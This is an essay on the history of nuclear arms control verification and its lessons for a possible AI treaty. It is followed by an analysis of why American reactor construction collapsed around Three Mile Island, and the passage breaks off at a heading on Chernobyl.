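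The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defences to two sites in each country, later one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Limiting defences made sense because a country that could shoot down whatever missiles its enemy had left after a first strike might be tempted to strike, and the enemy would build more missiles to make sure that some got through. Satellites could help check compliance, because missile defences needed enormous radars that took years to build.

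Negotiators came closer to limiting warheads in SALT II (1979) with a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one. To apply the rule, each side had to monitor the other's test flights. A missile under test radios measurements back to its engineers, and a foreign listening station can use this telemetry to estimate how much the missile can lift and how many warheads it releases. The Soviet Union encrypted some of its telemetry, and the two countries argued about this for years. The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both countries broadly observed its limits until 1986.

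### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, about two-thirds of them Soviet. A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because finding a single missile proves a violation. But these missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could miss them.

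The American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect almost any site at short notice. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government was willing to agree, American agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors could ask to see the most secret American plants. Washington settled for visits to listed sites, where inspectors counted the missiles, checked their serial numbers and watched their destruction.

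Each country also monitored a factory in the other. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a legal long-range missile that looked similar. Up to 30 American monitors lived beside the plant. They measured and weighed what left through designated gates and, if necessary, X-rayed it, but they never went inside. American inspectors did this work for two decades, as *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

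Inspectors at missile bases had to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 without opening the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that did this by measuring neutrons, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The detector gave inspectors the information they needed for the treaty but revealed little about the warheads' design.

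The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. It also banned encrypting telemetry, with a few exceptions each year. The two governments exchanged detailed lists of where every weapon was. Baker points out that such lists are useful even if they are false, because a visit to one base can expose the lie, which is much harder to do with a false national total.

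Neither government would let inspections endanger its second-strike capability. START allowed a country that feared an attack to disperse its weapons and suspend almost the entire verification system while it did so.

### An inspection under New START

New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in service. Under START, each missile had counted as carrying the number of warheads assigned to its type, but under New START inspectors counted the warheads on it. A bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, because bombers normally had none on board.

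An invented force, not far from the real American one, shows how the count worked.

| Weapon | Number deployed | Warheads counted on each | Warheads counted in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 240 | 4 | 960 |
| Bombers | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 700 | | 1,420 |
| Treaty limit | 700 | | 1,550 |

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice but named the base only after landing, and the host had to get them there within about a day. Officers at the base told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the crew opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them but not study their shape.

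Suppose the country in the table secretly puts two extra warheads on each of 80 silo missiles. It now has 1,580 warheads, 30 over the limit, and one silo missile in five carries more than declared. If the other side checks five random silo missiles a year, the chance of catching at least one false declaration is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, in the first year and 89% over two years. These are decent odds of catching such a small violation, and 30 extra warheads would be nearly useless against an enemy with several hundred on submarines.

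The New START negotiators dropped factory monitoring because it was expensive and had not proved very useful. They kept some exchange of telemetry. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the treaty didn't need it, but some senators insisted on it because it had been so prominent in START.

### Fewer warheads, with and without treaties

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the total at about 12,300 in June 2026, a fall of more than 80%, and says it is now rising as China builds more. The United States and Russia still have over 5,000 each, and China has more than 600, according to the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

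The treaties did not directly require this fall, because none of those that took effect limited the total number of warheads. They limited launchers, and later the warheads mounted on them. Either country could take a warhead off a missile and put it in storage. The American government has published yearly figures for its own stockpile, which leave out retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, and these show when its reductions happened.

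| September of | American warheads | Treaties at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 19,008 | START signed in July |
| 1994 | 10,979 | START takes effect in December |
| 2002 | 10,457 | START's cuts complete |
| 2009 | 5,113 | New START not yet signed |
| 2023 | 3,748 | New START in force, though Russia has suspended it |

The American stockpile fell by 42% in the three years before START took effect, and by only 5% in the next eight. Much of the early fall followed a speech in September 1991, in which President George H. W. Bush announced he would withdraw nearly all American short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied with similar cuts just over a week later. The two countries made these cuts without a treaty or inspections. The American stockpile halved in the 2000s because George W. Bush's administration decided it needed fewer weapons.

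George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty in 2002. It had no inspections of its own, and its limit applied on only one day, December 31, 2012. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis called it "domestic political theater". American intelligence concluded that it could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START's inspections ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because keeping more weapons cost too much.

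All this suggests that the end of the Cold War caused most of the fall in warheads. The SALT agreements of 1972 are further evidence, since the world total kept growing for 14 years after them.

But the treaties also influenced governments' decisions, rather than just recording them. Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and the agreement helped to end the Cold War. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined START and promised to give up the warheads on their soil. New START also seems to have restrained Russia as relations worsened. In September 2022, seven months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, which suggests that it did not want far fewer.

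### Violations, withdrawals and the end of New START

Each side accused the other of cheating, and the most serious accusations were against Moscow. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because one in the interior could help guide interceptors. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and took the radar down.

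In 2014 the United States accused Russia of flight-testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too. INF inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so the evidence came from satellites and other intelligence. American officials later said the tests had begun around 2008. Baker tentatively judges the detection adequate. But Russia did not return to compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

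The inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START have no known major failures, according to Baker, who also notes that neither country seems to have tried the worst violation, building far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed. The record is good, but the systems have not faced a hard test. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five agreements for lessons about AI, including the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a secret germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Russia kept an uninspected promise in 2012 because it could not afford the extra warheads, whereas the Soviet Union badly wanted biological weapons.

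Governments also left treaties openly. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. New START ended more slowly. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty could not be extended again because Putin and Joe Biden had already used its only extension in 2021.

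Before New START expired on 5 February 2026, Moscow offered to respect its limits for one more year if Washington did the same. Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026), and some American politicians argued that an extension would make it harder to answer China's build-up. The treaty's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without any cap for the first time in more than half a century. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but see little agreement on what might come next.

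There has been little progress since. The Russian government said in September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump wants a pact that also covers China, and after talks in Beijing in May he said that Xi Jinping had responded positively. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won", and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought that China had avoided committing to a three-way negotiation it considers unfair.

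China's reluctance is understandable, since a cap at today's numbers would freeze its arsenal at roughly an eighth of the American or Russian total, and neither country is likely to accept an equal cap that would let China catch up. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model to three nuclear powers of comparable rank.

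### What an AI inspector could count

Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear industry isn't used to make weapons, while arms control inspectors check a rival government's weapons. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on advanced AI might need both kinds, since companies train the most capable models and armed forces use them.

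Baker is cautiously optimistic about one part of the task, checking compliance with rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. The chips would keep records of the kind Shavit proposed, and inspectors would check on site that nobody had moved or tampered with them. Owners would worry about their secrets, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, which was surely more sensitive than the address of a data centre. Baker roughly estimates that the inspections would directly cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on those safeguards in 2022.

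This optimism depends on preparations that are far from complete. Engineers would have to develop chip mechanisms that are secure, affordable and acceptable to both sides. Cryptography may help with secrecy. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. This would serve the same purpose as the cover over the warheads in a New START inspection, but undeclared chips would still be a problem.

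Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted AI from forbidden AI. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, compares this with the INF Treaty, which worked because both sides could recognise the banned missiles. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, finds only a weak distinction at most stages of AI development. Data and algorithms have as many uses as the finished models, and computing power is only a little easier to classify.

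Hickey therefore thinks limiting weapons is more practical than limiting models. A drone needs a small model that reacts instantly, unlike the large ones in data centres, so governments could restrict drones without restricting commercial AI. But this wouldn't cover military planning or weapons research, for which an army would want much the same models as everyone else. Inspectors also couldn't be sure that the software they approved in a weapon was still there a day later.

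For the models themselves, Hickey suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other. Governments would test each other's models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or carrying out cyberattacks. Hickey admits that current tests are inconsistent and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A government would also hesitate to share the result if its model was good at finding an enemy's mobile missiles. The original Open Skies Treaty is not an encouraging precedent either, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

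Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, see a deeper gap between nuclear and AI inspection. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, using instruments such as neutron detectors, and AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do by examining its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

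The frequency of nuclear inspections would not suit AI either. Eighteen visits a year were enough for missiles that sat in the same silos for decades, but a data centre can switch tasks in seconds. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, proposes an AI treaty organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. That resembles the cameras at nuclear plants more than anything in New START.

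### How much certainty is enough

Negotiators can ruin an agreement by demanding too much proof of compliance. Panda and McKeon warn against basing the standard for AI verification on worst-case thinking. American planners feared a Soviet first strike throughout the Cold War, and a government that plans for the worst can always imagine a violation that inspectors would miss. Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, offered a more useful standard, under which verification was good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond.

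New START met Nitze's standard easily because a cheater could hide 30 extra warheads for a while without doing much harm. An AI treaty might not meet it. If a hidden project could produce a decisive advantage within months, a 67% chance of finding it within a year would be far too low. The same odds might be acceptable if AI progresses more gradually and no rival gets far ahead. Panda and McKeon's advice is therefore sound for many possible agreements, but people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence have reason to ask for more certainty than any nuclear treaty provided.

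Perry World House considers the usual objections to AI agreements real but overstated. Models change quickly, but armed forces take years to adopt them, so an agreement on military uses would not necessarily be outdated immediately. Because AI was developed commercially, some of the standards for testing it are already public. These points are fair for military uses, but they are less reassuring about the risk of a company losing control of its most capable system, which could happen before any army had adopted it.

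*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) reports that other sceptics doubt nuclear history is useful here and think it distracts from what is distinctive about AI, such as the leading role of private companies. McNamara would still borrow the idea of reciprocal steps, in which one power takes a modest safety measure and invites its rivals to match it. The best precedent is probably the exchange of such steps between Bush and Gorbachev in 1991. It needed no verification, but it came when neither leader felt much threatened by the other.

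Ferguson proposes a more ambitious step, a détente between the United States and China centred on AI arms control. The two countries would use their joint lead to keep the most powerful models away from everyone else. He argues that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic weapons, around 1970, but that China should want to talk now because it is behind and exposed to an American attack. The history he recounts gives reason to doubt this, since Stalin was behind in 1946 and built a bomb instead of accepting controls. China also avoids talks on nuclear limits now, while its arsenal is smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A lagging power might accept AI limits that bound the leader more tightly, but Ferguson's proposal would then need an American government willing to give up part of its lead.

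No such deal is in sight, and Panda and McKeon see that as a reason to do the technical work now. Baker would also start with a small inspection system that governments could expand later, as they did when they inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The history of nuclear test limits offers some support for this. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but neither ratified the treaty for years, largely because Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists took their instruments to each other's test sites and measured one explosion at each. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

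## Why the United States stopped building reactors

The argument that fear of nuclear power did more harm than nuclear power itself depends heavily on the example of the United States, where utilities ordered more reactors than in any other country and then cancelled over half of them. The industry was already in serious trouble before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the cancellations. Researchers still disagree about how much of that earlier trouble came from fear.

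### Too many orders

The reactor boom began in 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered the first commercial-scale plant from General Electric, according to Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out* (2016). General Electric and Westinghouse sold the early plants at fixed prices, which made reactors look cheaper than they were, and lost heavily on them. Other utilities rushed to order plants of their own, and federal regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974 alone.

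Utilities ordered so many reactors because demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year since around 1960. After the oil shock of 1973, it grew by only about 3% a year. A reactor can take a decade to plan and build. Over that time, a utility with 10 gigawatts of demand would have expected to need nearly 20, but would actually have needed about 13.

Utilities had more generating capacity than they needed, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, an essay by Koomey and Nathan Hultman. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than their customers use at the busiest hour. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the margin stayed at 30% or above through 1984.

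Borrowing also became much more expensive, and American interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. High rates hurt reactors more than gas plants, because a reactor's owner spends billions of dollars years before selling any electricity. If a company spends $1 billion evenly over six years and borrows at 6%, it owes about $1.2 billion when the reactor opens. If construction takes twelve years and the rate is 12%, it owes more than $2 billion.

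The industry made things worse by moving to much larger reactors before it had much experience with small ones. Some companies started construction with only 10% of the design finished. Regulation was also tightening. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that regulators had to change their licensing to comply with a new environmental law. The ruling delayed plants already under construction.

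Utilities were cancelling reactors well before the end of the 1970s. After placing an order in 1978, they ordered no more for decades, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

### The accident and the radiation

On 28 March 1979, a pump failure shut down Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The fuel was still producing heat after the shutdown, and about half the core melted. The containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete, kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

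Residents of the area received an average dose of 1.7 millirem, and the highest possible dose to anyone off the site was about 83 millirem, according to official figures in Poberejsky and Gex's *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (2024). A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural background radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 a year, according to The Saturday Evening Post. The average resident therefore received less than a week's worth of natural radiation, and everyone off the site received less than a year's worth. Four people on the site exceeded the regulatory limit of 3,000 millirem.

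Scientists disagree about whether such small doses do any harm. If the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose even at very low doses, the accident would cause one or two deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles.

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, officials contradicted each other, the governor advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, and well over 100,000 people left. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. In a poll taken just before the accident and cited in The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, 53% of Americans wanted more nuclear plants and 29% were opposed. Afterwards, opponents became a majority for the first time.

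### About 200 missing reactors

Utilities had 94 reactors under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. They finished 52 and cancelled the other 42. Before 1979, they had mostly cancelled reactors they hadn't started building, and had abandoned only three after construction began. Between 1980 and 1984, they abandoned 32 after construction began.

The plants that utilities did finish took far longer to build and cost far more. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, American reactors took 40 to 60 months to build in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Costs before interest rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the accident. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Ted Nordhaus argues that costs soared for the third of the fleet under construction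 in 1979, and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result.

Poberejsky and Gex tried to estimate what would have happened without the accident. Their method, called synthetic control, builds an imaginary comparison country out of real ones. It assigns each foreign country $j$ a weight $w_j$ and adds up their reactors:

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}$$

where $Y_{j,t}$ is the number of reactors in country $j$ in year $t$. A computer picks the weights that make $\hat{Y}$ match the American total as closely as possible before 1979. The same weights then give an estimate of how many reactors the United States would have had in later years.

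| Year | American reactors | Comparison country | Missing reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 | −29 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 | −3 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 | 85 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 | 120 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 | 190 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 | 188 |

Poberejsky and Gex conclude that the accident kept the United States from building about 200 reactors. If these had been about as big as late-1970s reactors, they would have prevented 31 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 1.23 million deaths from air pollution between 1979 and 2020. If reactors had also become about three times as powerful, the totals would have been 55 billion tonnes and 2.3 million deaths, which is the headline estimate. In that scenario, nuclear power supplies 94% of American electricity, and the last coal plant closes in 2002.

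The choice of comparison countries is a serious weakness. Belgium, Spain and Sweden also stopped building reactors, and Poberejsky and Gex left them out, arguing that countries that had also cut back would contaminate the comparison. That makes sense if these countries stopped because of Three Mile Island. But if they stopped because of high costs or weak demand, leaving them out removes the best evidence that the United States would have stopped even without the accident.

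The countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union, differed greatly from the United States. France and Japan had little fuel of their own, while the United States had plenty of coal and gas, and Soviet planners didn't have to satisfy private investors. No other country had a fleet nearly as large as the American one, so the weights have to scale the others up, which magnifies any such differences. The comparison country also matches the United States poorly at some points before the accident, with 37% fewer reactors in 1970.

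The estimate that reactors would have become more powerful is much weaker still. Poberejsky and Gex found that in years when inventors received more patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources", builders started work on larger reactors, by about 7 megawatts for each extra patent. The number of these patents collapsed after 1979. They estimated how many there would have been without the accident, and from that calculated that a new reactor in 2020 would have produced about 4,000 megawatts instead of 1,250.

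But that patent class mainly covers things like nuclear batteries, which run on radioactive decay. Reactors and nuclear power stations have their own classes, and patents in those classes did not predict larger reactors. The largest reactors in operation today each produce less than 1,800 megawatts, even though France, Japan and later China kept building reactors. Size also has disadvantages. If a 4,000-megawatt reactor shuts down unexpectedly, the grid operator must replace 4,000 megawatts within seconds.

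A grid that is 94% nuclear would be awkward to run. The imagined fleet's capacity of around 450 gigawatts is about equal to average American demand. Demand falls well below that on a mild night and rises far above it on a summer afternoon, so many reactors would have to cut output at night, and other plants would have to cover the peaks. Poberejsky and Gex subtract fossil-fuel generation from yearly totals, which don't show these swings.

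The death toll rests on a figure of about 40 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which comes from a forecast by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA expected a proposed rule to prevent 1,300 deaths in 2030, and Poberejsky and Gex treat this as the number for every year. They also quote an older European estimate of 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power. With that figure, the toll in the scenario without bigger reactors falls from 1.23 million to roughly 750,000. (It could also be too low, since American coal plants were much dirtier in the 1980s than they are now.)

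### Trouble before Three Mile Island

Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Scott Peters of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, said at the time that utilities had "suddenly found that they were overcommitted" after the oil embargo of 1973. A year after the accident, Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that the industry had begun fighting for survival well before it.

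The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency in Washington state, is an extreme example of the mistakes utilities could make on their own. It tried to build five reactors of three different designs at once. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

Poberejsky and Gex reply that even more cancellations came in the five years after the accident, and that most of the abandoned construction sites date from then. They are right about the timing, but it doesn't show what caused the cancellations. Utilities that had ordered too many reactors in 1973 would have had many half-built ones by 1980, along with far too much capacity and interest rates near 20%. A 1978 law had also opened the electricity market to independent producers, whose investors had to pay for overruns themselves. Regulators paused licensing for only about a year after the accident. They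 issued no permits for new plants until 2012, but no company applied for one until 2007.

The accident probably did lead utilities to abandon some half-built reactors, but they had already nearly stopped ordering new ones. It would then have prevented closer to 42 reactors than 200, and some of the 42 would have failed anyway. Even so, the damage could be large. If utilities had completed all 42 at one gigawatt each, run them 80% of the time and replaced only coal for thirty years, they would have avoided about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and, at 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power, around 215,000 deaths.

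Utilities had no reason to count the deaths from coal pollution because they didn't pay for them. A company with too much capacity could save money by abandoning a reactor and running its old coal plants more, even if the reactor would have been better for everyone else. Some of the harm that people attribute to anti-nuclear fear may therefore have come from letting coal plants pollute for free.

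The 40% figure is good evidence that the 1979 accident was not the only cause, but it is weaker evidence against fear as a cause, since protests, lawsuits and tighter safety rules had also begun years before the accident.

### What made reactors so expensive

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) looked for the causes of overruns in five decades of American cost data. They first checked whether companies got better with practice. Most technologies' costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles, but the cost of American reactors more than doubled each time. Design changes don't fully explain this increase, because the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs that companies built most often.

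Between 1976 and 1987, about 72% of the increase in the cost of one common Westinghouse design came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the equipment, materials and labour in the plant itself. The amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour also fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, right after the accident, and over the whole period it fell five or six times as fast as in other construction. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for tools or materials, or were in each other's way.

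To find out how much of the rise in reactor costs was due to safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction.

That 30% probably underestimates the effect of safety rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues count morale and scheduling separately, but constant changes to the rules can damage both. A government database from 1988 lists new regulations, rework and low morale together as causes of the indirect costs. Westinghouse later redesigned the containment so that natural air flow could cool the reactor in an emergency, which required a steel shell five times as thick. The thicker shell is a safety cost too, although the company chose the design. But the containment accounts for only a few per cent of a plant's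 cost, so the share may be quite different in the rest of the plant.

### France and South Korea

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) argued in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that reactors don't always become more expensive as a country builds more of them. If they did, fear couldn't be the main reason the United States stopped building them. The three collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and found that the United States was an outlier. Costs rose more slowly in most other countries, and in South Korea they fell steadily.

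Koomey and Hultman wrote a response with Arnulf Grubler, who had studied the French programme. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016), they objected that the figures leave out interest. Leaving it out makes slow projects look cheaper than they are. The French total is €73 billion in the figures that Lovering and colleagues used, but €106 billion with interest and some missing engineering costs. Koomey and colleagues also pointed out that costs fell in the modern era in only one of the seven countries, South Korea, whose figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.

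Critics of Lovering and colleagues are right to count interest when measuring what a reactor costs its owner. The overnight cost, which excludes interest, is still useful for comparing how well countries build, because a jump in interest rates doesn't affect it. The two groups also disagree less than they seem to, since Lovering and colleagues' data show that steep cost increases are not inevitable, and the critics are right that costs rose at least somewhat almost everywhere.

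France is the more useful comparison because its costs are better documented. After the 1973 oil shock, its government ordered a large series of similar reactors from one manufacturer for one national utility, and nuclear power now supplies about two-thirds of the country's electricity. Grubler found that French costs still rose sharply. Benson's *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2019) reviews more recent work with better data, which found that Grubler's estimates for the later reactors were too high and that costs fell by about 10% with each doubling of experience when the same firm built the same design.

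South Korea had similar advantages. It began by importing proven foreign reactors, and a single state-owned company designs, builds and runs its plants. In the United States, dozens of utilities hired different engineering firms to build different versions of the same reactor, which may be why they gained so little from repetition.

In 2012 investigators discovered that suppliers to South Korea's reactors had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, so some of the country's cost advantage may have come from lax checking. But the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* also gives an American example of cheap construction. A utility in Florida completed St. Lucie 2 in six years, for $3,100 per kilowatt, when others under the same federal regulator were taking more than twice as long. Strict rules didn't make it impossible to build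 a reactor at a reasonable price.

### How much of the regulation came from fear

Benson compared states to look for the effects of public opposition. The federal government sets the rules on radiation safety, but state agencies control land, water and electricity prices, which gives opponents many chances to delay a plant. If reactors cost more in states with stronger environmental politics only because everything costs more there, coal plants in those states should have cost more too.

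Benson compared 111 reactors and 116 coal plants, most of them begun in the 1960s and 1970s, using an index of how liberal each state's policies were. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the gap between an average state and one more liberal than five in six, was associated with 21% higher costs for reactors and about 8% longer construction. For coal plants, costs were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reactors also cost more in states where more people said in a 1973 survey that the government spent too little on the environment.

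This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. The margin of error for coal runs from about 16% lower costs to 27% higher, so the true effect on coal plants could be as large as the one on reactors. Benson has no direct measure of opposition to individual plants, and the number of environmental groups in a state did not predict costs. Several of the results become marginal once he adjusts for local price levels. In his comparison between countries, giving regional governments more power in the most democratic countries went with higher costs for coal plants and dams as well as reactors. This may just mean that any huge project is harder to build there.

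Opponents were sometimes right, even if their opposition raised costs. Diablo Canyon in California opened about a decade late after protests and lawsuits, many of them about earthquakes. In 1981 it emerged that workers had mixed up the drawings for its two reactors and put earthquake supports in the wrong places. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that activists had to become experts in reactor design and regulation, and that whatever safety culture the industry had began with them.

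Three Mile Island had also exposed real faults. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the operators in Pennsylvania never received a proper warning. Better training and sharing of information were sensible responses, and American reactors later became much more reliable, producing about 60% of their maximum output in the early 1980s and about 90% by 2000. Rules that forced builders to tear out finished work are harder to defend, as are delays that added years of interest with little gain in safety. Nobody has separated the cost of justified rules from the cost of excessive ones, so we can't tell how many reactors fear alone prevented.

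### Vogtle, restarts and new orders

The Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how expensive American reactors can be even without much public opposition. Its two new reactors, both Westinghouse AP1000s, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt with interest, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion. Georgia's politicians supported the project, customers paid for part of it in advance, and the federal government guaranteed billions in loans. But the builders started before they had finished the detailed design, and workers on the AP1000 projects laid concrete at least eight times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair of reactors that year after spending $9 billion.

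Poberejsky and Gex blame Three Mile Island for some of this, because the industry built so little for thirty years afterward that it had to start almost from scratch. Vogtle's builders did lack experienced workers and suppliers, but costs had also risen with every new batch of reactors in the 1970s, when the industry had plenty of practice.

Vogtle's electricity looks less expensive to people who give more weight to the distant future. One widely used estimate puts the cost of power from such a plant as high as $228 per megawatt-hour, assuming a 40-year life and a 7% return for investors. Poberejsky and Gex get $81 by assuming an 80-year life, somewhat cheaper construction and a required return that starts at 4% and falls over time. Few private investors would accept those terms, though a government might.

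The federal government is now trying to restart the industry. In June 2026 it conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans to buy slow-to-make parts for up to ten AP1000 reactors, as reported in World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). In October the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed its approval of the design, with changes based on experience, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026).

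That month the Department of Commerce also outlined a $120 billion agreement with South Korea to build six AP1000s and two Korean reactors in the United States (World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026)). The agreement is non-binding (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S.* (2026)) and names no sites. It sets aside $100 billion for construction and the rest for contingencies. The construction budget comes to about $10,500 per kilowatt before interest, so the planners don't seem to expect costs as low as South Korea's.

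Restarting a closed reactor should be much cheaper than building a new one. The undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019, when it closed at a time when natural gas was very cheap (Physics Today). In 2024 its owner announced that it would reopen the reactor to supply Microsoft with electricity.

Palisades in Michigan, which closed in 2022, is further along. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in late August 2026 but had to stop in September when a fuel assembly tilted over. Engineers built a special machine to retrieve it, and all 204 assemblies were in place by 30 November (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in October that the plant would restart before the end of the year (Combs, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*, 2026). Holtec still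 has to test the safety systems, bring the reactor up to its normal temperature and pressure, and start the chain reaction.

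## Chernobyl and the worldwide slowdown in reactor building

American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, but much of the rest of the world kept building them. In the 15 years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, about 20 new reactors came online each year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Five years after the accident, the number had fallen to four. Three economists have estimated that the world lost 318 million years of life to air pollution because of the reactors that weren't built. Chernobyl explains only part of the slowdown. The accident turned people against nuclear power, but the number of reactors going into construction had already been falling for about ten years.

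### The accident and its victims

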